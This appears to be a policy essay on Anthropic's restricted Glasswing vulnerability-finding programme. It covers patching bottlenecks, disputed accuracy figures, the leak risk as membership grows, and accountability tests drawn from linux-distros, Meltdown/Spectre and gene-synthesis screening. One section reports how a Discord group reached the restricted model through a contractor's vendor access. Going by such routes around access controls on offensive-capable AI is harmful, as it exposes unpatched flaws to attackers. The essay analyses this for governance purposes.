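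Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The 1,654 duplicates in the ledger therefore show that Anthropic sorted its findings badly. VulnCheck is also wrong to read them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for VulnCheck's worry.

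VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. That rate includes previously reported bugs and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and it doesn't cover unreviewed findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

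Professional testers got a very different result when they checked findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they judged 97 serious findings in 48 projects and rejected only one. Eleven others were real but repeated known problems. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of software, since experts had already searched curl heavily. Maintainers also apply a stricter test, asking whether an attacker could ever use the bug in that program rather than only whether it exists.

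### Why patching became the bottleneck

Mythos Preview made flaws much easier to find but did much less to speed up the rest of the work. Someone has to reproduce each suspected flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a repair that doesn't break other programs, test it and release it. On average, maintainers took two weeks to patch a serious flaw the model had found. Several told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

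Companies can fix their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, compared with 97 known repairs in Anthropic's own open-source work. Anthropic attributes the difference to volunteers and coordinated disclosure, which company teams don't have to wait for. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. Still, it complicates the case for restriction, because the customers made far more known repairs with a weaker, public model.

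Anthropic also ran short of people to check its findings. In October it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In response, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports without human review to maintainers who sign up.

Anthropic clears its queue by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers, who check them instead. By early October it had sent nearly 5,000 to projects that wanted them. The November dashboard shows only 3,225 because Anthropic had found many duplicates and withdrawn other reports. Some maintainers may therefore have investigated the same bug twice.

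Cornelißen writes that on 26 October curl stopped taking private reports of low- and medium-severity security flaws, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. People must now post these reports publicly, which saves the maintainers work but lets attackers read about a flaw as soon as the maintainers do.

### Which repairs reach outsiders

The strongest argument for the head start is that it led to repairs in code that many people share. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that identify websites and make a fake bank site look genuine. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, and a hospital in Nigeria can benefit even if no one there has heard of Glasswing. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions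 earlier with Opus 4.6.

These repairs protect only people who install them, and a burst of public fixes can briefly make things worse for people who update slowly.

The benefits of fixing a private system spread much less widely. If a bank repairs its own payment software, its customers are safer, but other banks don't benefit unless they use the same code. Fixes to commercial products fall somewhere in between. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release, which directly helped only its customers.

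Anthropic can't simply scan a small water company's control software itself, because its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source code only where Anthropic has permission to test it. In April 2026, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* predicted that Anthropic would miss things and that people with no say in its choices would suffer the consequences.

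Members can also help outsiders by sharing what they learn. Anthropic's confidentiality rules at first hindered this. In May, Anthropic began letting partners share findings and methods with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. A bank outside the group could then learn what kind of mistake had been found in a member's payment system and check its own for the same mistake, though it would have to do so with a weaker model.

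### Money and tools for maintainers

Anthropic's early support, including its $4 million in donations, was small compared with the amount of repair work needed. In May the company also partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort incoming reports. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

The largest commitment came on 21 August. The Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million to organisations that help open-source maintainers, for three kinds of work:

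- patching current flaws in widely used projects
- automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy
- redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work

The Next Web (2026) linked the $35 million fund to patching that couldn't keep up with the flaws the model found. The money comes as credits for Claude, and Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants. Credits can pay for a model to draft and test a repair, but not for a volunteer's time reviewing it. They will be useful to an organisation with its own engineers, but a lone maintainer who already has too many reports would probably prefer a much smaller sum in cash.

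OSS Scanner has a similar limit, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as being for important, established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. OpenSSL, a cryptography library that much of the internet uses, fits that description. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the model's raw output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer could verify them at once.

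Projects in the scheme can pause the reports, and the usual 90-day limit doesn't apply to unvalidated findings. These terms are sensible, but they still leave the projects with the least spare time waiting for reviewed reports, which arrive more slowly.

### No comparison group

None of these figures measure how many attacks Glasswing prevented. Finding that out would require comparing the software that members scanned with similar software that they didn't.

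An independent count suggests that disclosures of serious security flaws increased after Mythos. CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, had about 1,300 high and critical entries from notable organisations in June, about 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). Some of the increase would probably have happened without Glasswing, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April and many security teams were using other public models by then.

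VulnCheck used a narrower count and came to the opposite conclusion, that the launch exaggerated the danger. It found 442 entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. But exploitation could also be rare because the programme succeeded and maintainers patched the flaws before attackers found them. The count also misses much of the partners' work, because a company that uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product doesn't have to credit Anthropic.

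Comparing break-ins at members and non-members wouldn't show whether Mythos helped, either. Anthropic picked members because so many people depend on their software, which also makes them attractive to attackers. They also have larger security teams than most companies, so if they suffered fewer break-ins, the reason might be Mythos or those teams.

Anthropic could have run a fairer test in the open-source work. It couldn't scan every project at once, so some had to wait anyway. It could have taken several hundred similar projects, excluding the few too important to delay, scanned a random half first, and later compared how many flaws attackers had exploited in each half. This would have shown how much an early scan helps a project's users, which is close to what outsiders want to know.

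The lasting value of a head start also depends on how many flaws there are to find. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, described two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The number of flaws might be huge but finite, in which case defenders could eventually fix them all. Or each new model might reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, and defenders would have to start again with every release.

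On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had found additional critical flaws in major browsers and operating systems. These programs are among the most closely examined in the world, and several of their makers were launch partners. The result fits either of Stamos's possibilities, but it means that six months of work with the earlier models had left serious flaws in these programs.

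By November a comparable open-weight model was available to anyone, and most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. The head start protected people who use wolfSSL or Firefox and keep them up to date, but the evidence doesn't show that most of the dangerous flaws were fixed in time.

### The unauthorised access in April

Anthropic lost some control over the model almost immediately. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

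According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group worked out where the model was by combining that person's access with information from an earlier leak about Anthropic's practices. It reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was investigating access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that the group had got beyond them or affected Anthropic's core systems.

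The damage seems to have been small, partly because the intruders wanted to try a secret model and were willing to tell a reporter about it, which a foreign intelligence service wouldn't have done. Anthropic had the power to cut users off, but the intruders still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the launch.

Anthropic tightened its entry conditions in June and again in October. The June announcement doesn't mention the April case, so it isn't clear how far that case led to the June change. The new conditions apply to customers, but the April group got in through a supplier.

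### Whether each new member adds risk

The White House cited the April case when it opposed adding about 70 members. The argument is that an attacker needs to succeed at only one of the organisations with access, by bribing or tricking an employee or breaking into a computer.

The risk of a break-in could grow quickly as more members get access. Suppose each member has a chance p of letting an intruder in during a year, independently of the others. With n members, the chance that at least one lets an intruder in is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance is 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200.

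The reply is that each member's risk of a leak (p) matters as much as the number of members (n). If strict conditions cut each member's risk to 0.1%, the chance of a leak among 200 members is only 18%, less than half the chance among 50 careless ones. These percentages are invented, since nobody has published real ones. Still, they illustrate how better security can more than make up for a larger group, but a larger group is still riskier than a small one with equally good security.

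The number of members is also an incomplete measure of risk because it leaves out vendors and individual users. The April group got in through a vendor, so the same leak could have happened even if Anthropic had admitted no partners. A contractor that works for several members could expose them all at once. A company with 75 approved users offers an attacker more targets than one with three, although each counts as a single member. Limiting users and checking suppliers would probably reduce the risk more than limiting membership.

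Risk also depends on the kind of access. In August, Anthropic argued that the greatest danger comes from users who can instruct a model directly. A thousand customers of its narrower products could therefore add less risk than a few dozen new members with direct access.

Intruders might not need the model if they could steal a list of the flaws it has found. In November more than 4,000 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no known patch. Anthropic, the firms that check its findings and the maintainers all hold details of some of these flaws, and partners keep similar records about their own software. Each new member creates another such record but also brings people who can fix flaws. A member adds little to the danger if it fixes what it finds within days, but adds more if it scans everything and patches slowly, because its list of unpatched flaws grows.

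Glasswing grew from about 50 members to about 200 in June. If Anthropic published the number of security incidents before and after the expansion, and whether each began with a member or a vendor, outsiders could see which kind of control was failing. A single leak through a vendor in April is too little evidence to show this.

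## What makes an access decision accountable

A decision about access is accountable when whoever makes it has to give reasons to someone who can impose a consequence if the reasons aren't good enough. If Anthropic published its security incidents, outsiders could judge how well it guards the model, but the company wouldn't be accountable to them if they could do nothing about what they read. An official who can switch off a model without explaining why has power over the company but may not be accountable to anyone.

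In *Public-Private Cybersecurity* (Texas Law Review, 2017), law professor Kristen Eichensehr studies what happens to accountability when companies take on security work that people expect of a government. She borrows legal scholar Martha Minow's definition: "being answerable to authority that can mandate desirable conduct" and can punish breaches of known obligations. Someone has to oversee the work as it happens, and people harmed by it need a way to seek redress. Voters and courts provide both for governments, at least in theory. Companies escape most of these checks because they don't stand for election, receive freedom-of-information requests or owe anyone constitutional due process.

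When a government hires a contractor, it can write such duties into the contract. Eichensehr found that in cybersecurity there was often no contract, because the companies had chosen the work themselves. Neither side wanted one, because without it the companies avoided supervision and legal liability, and the government got free help and could deny involvement. Glasswing began in much the same way, with a company that picked its own task and partners while talking informally to officials.

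She doesn't assume that the government would do better. American agencies bought software flaws and kept some secret for spying, while software companies paid researchers to report flaws so that they could fix them. The companies often served the public well, but she calls the private sector "a fickle guardian of public values", since they did so only because their interests happened to match the public's.

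Three days after Glasswing's launch, the former US Justice Department official David Kris came to a similar view in *Non-State Entities and National Security* (Kris, 2026), though he was writing about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon rather than about Mythos. He objects that companies with power over national security don't answer to voters, and that governments have begun to coerce those companies through private deals and threats. Requiring both sides to disclose their dealings would help with both problems, since an official is less likely to threaten a company if the public will soon read about it.

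### Seven tests

Seven tests for an access decision follow from this work.

1. Published criteria: an applicant can't hold anyone to a standard that she hasn't seen.
2. A public list of members: Eichensehr distinguishes fairness to one person from fairness in sharing out a scarce resource, such as when a government gives more information about threats to one industry than to another that is suffering just as much. Outsiders need a list to see the second kind of unfairness.
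3. Reasons for refusal: without them an applicant can't correct a mistake or argue with a judgement.
4. Appeal: someone who didn't make the first decision can change it.
5. Conflict-of-interest rules: people who would gain from a decision have to say so and, where possible, leave it to others.
6. Outside review: someone independent can inspect the decisions as a whole and force a change.
7. An end date: a contractor's power runs out with the contract, and the government then has to decide whether to renew it. An informal arrangement carries on by default.

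Appeals and outside review catch different mistakes. Only refused applicants will appeal. If a developer admits a careless company because it is a good customer, neither of them will complain, so an outside reviewer has to look for such cases.

A group could pass all seven tests and still choose badly, because the tests show only whether someone could discover and correct a bad choice. They also take time, so a group set up in an emergency can reasonably skip some at first.

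### What secrecy can justify

Microsoft and the US government sometimes take over botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. This was the best-supervised work that Eichensehr examined, although it begins in secret. The company or agency presents its evidence to a federal judge under seal, because criminals who knew in advance would move their operations. The judge can refuse, and in two cases judges made Microsoft post bonds of $250,000 and $300,000. After the takeover, the court publishes the documents and waits several months before making the order final, so anyone wrongly accused has time to object.

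A weakness of the method is that no opponent had ever tested the evidence, because no accused person had turned up to object. Eichensehr suggests that judges appoint a lawyer to argue the absent side. But the secrecy was short and an independent person saw the evidence before anyone acted, neither of which was true of the June ban on foreign users.

The need for secrecy can justify limiting how the first three tests apply to model access. Published criteria can leave out the classified evaluation of a model's hacking ability. A small water company may not want attackers to know that it has just begun looking for flaws in its systems, so the list could omit its name for six months and count it under its sector and country. That reason doesn't apply to Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which Anthropic named at the launch. Whoever refuses access based on intelligence could state the conclusion without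 revealing the source.

Secrecy can change how appeals and outside reviews work, but access decisions should still have both, because a judge or a reviewer with a security clearance can read the evidence in private. There seems to be no good reason to hide the conflict-of-interest rules or the end date, since neither would help an attacker.

### The linux-distros mailing list

People who fix software have run closed groups for years. One is linux-distros, a private mailing list for the makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install. A researcher who finds a serious flaw can tell the list a few days before telling the public, so that the distributions can have their fixes ready when the flaw is announced.

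*Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules for the list run by Openwall, a security project. An embargo on a flaw's details can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw. A member that leaks must tell the list at once, investigate, and report how far the leak went. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix it.

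The list has nine membership criteria. For example, a distribution must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing and unaffiliated member of the wider community, must vouch for the applicant. Applicants make their case on a public mailing list, where anyone can comment. In May 2025, Openwall's page named 21 Linux members, including Debian, Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft.

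In 2023, openEuler, a Linux distribution started by the Chinese company Huawei, applied to join the list under these rules. The list's administrator, who writes under the name Solar Designer, thought openEuler almost met the nine criteria and that the list would have to accept it if it went by those alone. But some members feared that sharing flaws with openEuler would break American export law. In the public message *Re: linux-distros membership application of openEuler*, Solar Designer (2023) argued that this fear looked legally unjustified, but still kept openEuler out for the time being because frightened members would use the list less.

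He therefore refused an applicant for a reason that wasn't in the criteria and that he thought was mistaken. But he published all of this, along with his count of the opinions on each side (two to four for each) and four ways the list might admit such a member later, and he asked for replies. Seletskiy (2023), who represented another distribution, raised a more serious objection the same day. As he understood it, a 2021 Chinese rule requires people to report flaws to the government within two days, which could have conflicted directly with the embargo. openEuler was still not on the member list in May 2025.

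Two months earlier, a security team for Rocky Linux, another distribution, had applied. The administrator, Solar Designer, was affiliated with Rocky Linux, so he declared this and asked others to review the application. A member from Oracle Linux supported it and thanked him for being open. Neal Gompa, who works on several other distributions, raised six objections. Solar Designer answered each in public, with some help from others, and then approved his own team's application. A stricter rule would have required someone else to make the final decision, but outsiders could at least read the whole argument and judge it for themselves.

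The list has no separate body that hears appeals. It depends on researchers who choose to send it the flaws they find, and they can stop if they lose confidence in it. People outside the group have much less influence. Wadepohl, who looks after tens of thousands of internet-connected devices, complained that most Linux systems are built into products rather than being distributions, and that the makers of those products get security news late. That delay can leave the products open to attack. UCLA (2026) reports that after researchers disclosed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail on 29 April 2026, a working exploit was public within 24 hours and attacks were reported by the next day.

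The group also publishes how long it keeps reports secret, so anyone can check its record against its 14-day limit. From January to October 2026 it handled 139 reports, with a median embargo of 6.7 days, according to Openwall (2026). The longest gap before public posting was nearly 58 days, for a report labeled "AI slop" when it was posted. Several others went well past the limit, although some of those flaws were already public elsewhere.

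Secrecy has become harder to keep. The list received 69 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 40 in the same period of 2025, according to that record and the earlier one from Openwall (2025). On 7 May, a researcher named Hyunwoo Kim sent it a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag and asked for a five-day embargo. The embargo lasted four hours because someone unconnected with him published an exploit before there was a patch, The Record reports. The list's maintainers then asked Kim to publish his own account immediately (InfoQ, 2026). Later that month, Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quoted a fellow maintainer who was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with a language model, since others could so easily find it too. Coopersmith thought other overloaded maintainers agreed.

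The list differs from a restricted model in several ways. Adding a member takes almost no resources, so the list never has to rank two good applicants, whereas computing power for a model is limited. Openwall doesn't sell the flaws. And a member of the list has secret knowledge of one flaw at a time, for a few days, while a user of Mythos can look for new flaws in any software for as long as access lasts. But the list's rule that an embargo ends once the secret is out would also work well for a restricted model, whose restrictions could end once anyone can download a comparable one.

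### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in the design of their processors. The flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, could let one program read another's secrets, and they affected most of the world's computers. Nobody could fix them alone, because that required changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services. The companies planned to announce the flaws jointly on 9 January 2018. But outsiders worked out part of the secret from unusual changes to Linux, the press reported it, and the companies published on 3 January instead.

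Google usually gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, but it extended the deadline in this case. For seven months, the chip makers and Google chose whom to tell, without published criteria. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft knew early. The makers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, learned about the flaws only in late December, and the makers of OpenBSD weren't told at all. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, complained that Intel's embargo had kept it from working out what the flaws meant for its customers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel maintainer, later said that Intel had kept the commercial distributions from talking to one another and had left out Debian, which a large share of servers run.

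The US government's computer emergency team also found out about the flaws from the news. In January 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven companies to ask why they had set up the embargo and whether they had considered its effect on those outside it. Intel replied that it hadn't told the government because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. The Wall Street Journal had reported that some of Intel's Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, knew before American officials did. Senators complained about this at a hearing that July.

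The companies had to explain themselves, but only afterwards, and Congress imposed no penalty. The Linux kernel developers, whose help the chip makers needed, got a more useful result. In 2019 they published a procedure for handling secret hardware flaws that lets them bring in the experts they need and names contacts at the main companies and distributions. Intel couldn't easily ignore it, because its processors need Linux to work well. Glasswing's critics don't have that leverage, because Anthropic can run its programme without the people it leaves out.

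The chip makers had a reason to be stricter than a developer, because they couldn't take back what they told someone about a processor flaw, whereas a developer can switch off a user's access. Their secrecy also had a natural end date, since it had no purpose once the fixes were ready. But a company that the chip makers left out only got its fixes late, while one that a developer leaves out may never learn what the model would have found in its code.

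### Gene-synthesis screening

The third group decides about customers, as Anthropic does. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of the largest companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to follow a published protocol. Under the protocol, members compare each order with a shared database of dangerous genes, check the customer's identity and institution, look more closely at anything suspicious, and keep their records for at least eight years. The consortium names its members publicly and has estimated that they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

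The members share the rules, but each company makes its own decisions. This avoids much of the cartel problem, since no company votes on a competitor's customers. A scientist whom one company wrongly refuses can go to another, but so can a terrorist. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's agreement, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, some of them members, and 36 shipped the DNA. This outside test found what the companies' own checks had missed, but the researchers had no power to make any company change.

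People who don't belong to an institution, such as amateur biologists, have the most trouble getting approved, and the protocol doesn't give them a common place to appeal. Joining the consortium is voluntary, and a careful company pays for checks that a competitor can skip. In 2024 the US government tried to correct this by requiring scientists with federal grants to buy from companies that screen. The following year President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules.

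A DNA company can compare an order with genes that experts already consider dangerous, but an AI developer has no such list for requests to a model. Developers could still copy the DNA companies' division of work by agreeing on what evidence a hospital or a maintainer must provide, while each developer decides on its own applicants and keeps records that an auditor can check.

### The tests applied to four arrangements

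The table's last column describes a design that nobody has built. Published proposals for an independent industry body mostly cover testing models, so the column assumes the version adapted for choosing users, with neutral rule-writers, paid staff and a separate appeals panel.

| Test | April partner list | 26 June US-approved list | October CVP | Independent industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
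| Published criteria | No | No | Yes for the two lower tiers, though Anthropic can change them | Yes, from people with no stake in the market |
| Public list of members | Eleven names; more than 40 others withheld | None known | No | Undecided; totals at least |
| Reasons for refusal | No | No | Not promised | Yes, by a fixed date |
| Appeal | No | None set out, and courts could do little | No; reapply to Anthropic after seven days | Yes, to the separate panel |
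| Conflict-of-interest rules | None published | None published | None published | Members neither see nor vote on applications |
| Outside review | No | Questions from Congress | No; the US government helps choose top-tier users | Yes, if auditors can sample decisions |
| End date | No | None announced, though the controls ended four days later | No | Only if its contracts with developers expire |

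The June list was the least accountable, even though a public authority was behind it. Voters can remove a government, but that did little to help a company waiting to learn whether it would regain its security tools. Congress's questions were the only outside check, and they could not restore anyone's access.

October's programme is the only existing arrangement that clearly passes a test. Anthropic gives applicants detailed requirements and emails them a decision, but it doesn't promise to explain a refusal. The government's part in the top tier doesn't count as outside review, because officials who help to make a decision can't independently check it. Their involvement may even make accountability worse by obscuring who is responsible. Eichensehr noticed a similar confusion when security companies accused foreign states of hacking. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had acted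 alone or the government had given it the evidence, so they didn't know whom to hold responsible.

The industry body looks the most accountable on paper, partly because it hasn't had to refuse anyone. linux-distros, a small, mostly voluntary group, also had good written rules, and openEuler's application showed how the group's administrator would behave when members were nervous. Anthropic's programme has stricter security and much clearer deadlines than linux-distros, but it is far less open about who is in and why others are not.

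### A maintainer who is refused

Suppose a volunteer in Uruguay maintains a software library that reads medical scans. Hospitals in many countries run it inside commercial products, and most don't know her name. She asks to use a Mythos model to search the library for flaws and is refused.

In April she could have applied for access through Anthropic's scheme for open-source maintainers. If Anthropic had turned her down, only its staff could have explained or reversed the decision. The Linux Foundation might have spoken up for her, but it had no vote. The hospitals had no part in the decision, although they had a strong interest in the outcome.

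On 26 June her case would have been hopeless for a different reason. The government's exemption covered approved American organisations and their employees, and she worked for none of them, so Anthropic couldn't have admitted her on its own. The Commerce Department could have explained the refusal and reversed it, but nothing required it to answer her. A member of Congress could have asked on her behalf, though she isn't anybody's constituent. A judge probably wouldn't have considered whether officials had been wrong about her.

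From October she has a much better chance, because she can apply for Defense Access as an individual. If Anthropic refuses, all she can do is apply again. The rules tell rejected applicants to check whether they picked the wrong account or the wrong kind of verification, but Anthropic may instead doubt that her work is real. Without a stated reason, she has to guess which evidence to improve. She can download a copy of her application, which would help an outside reviewer, but there isn't one. The US government has no announced role at her tier, so only Anthropic can explain, review or reverse the decision.

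An independent body would have to give the maintainer a written reason for its decision by a fixed date. If its staff rejected her because they thought her library was too obscure, she could show the appeals panel which hospital products contain it, and the panel could order her admission. An auditor might later notice that the body kept refusing maintainers outside the United States and Europe. However, if every developer used the same body and the panel also got it wrong, she would have nowhere else to apply. The panel also couldn't overrule the Commerce Department, so a new export ban could shut her out even after she won her appeal.
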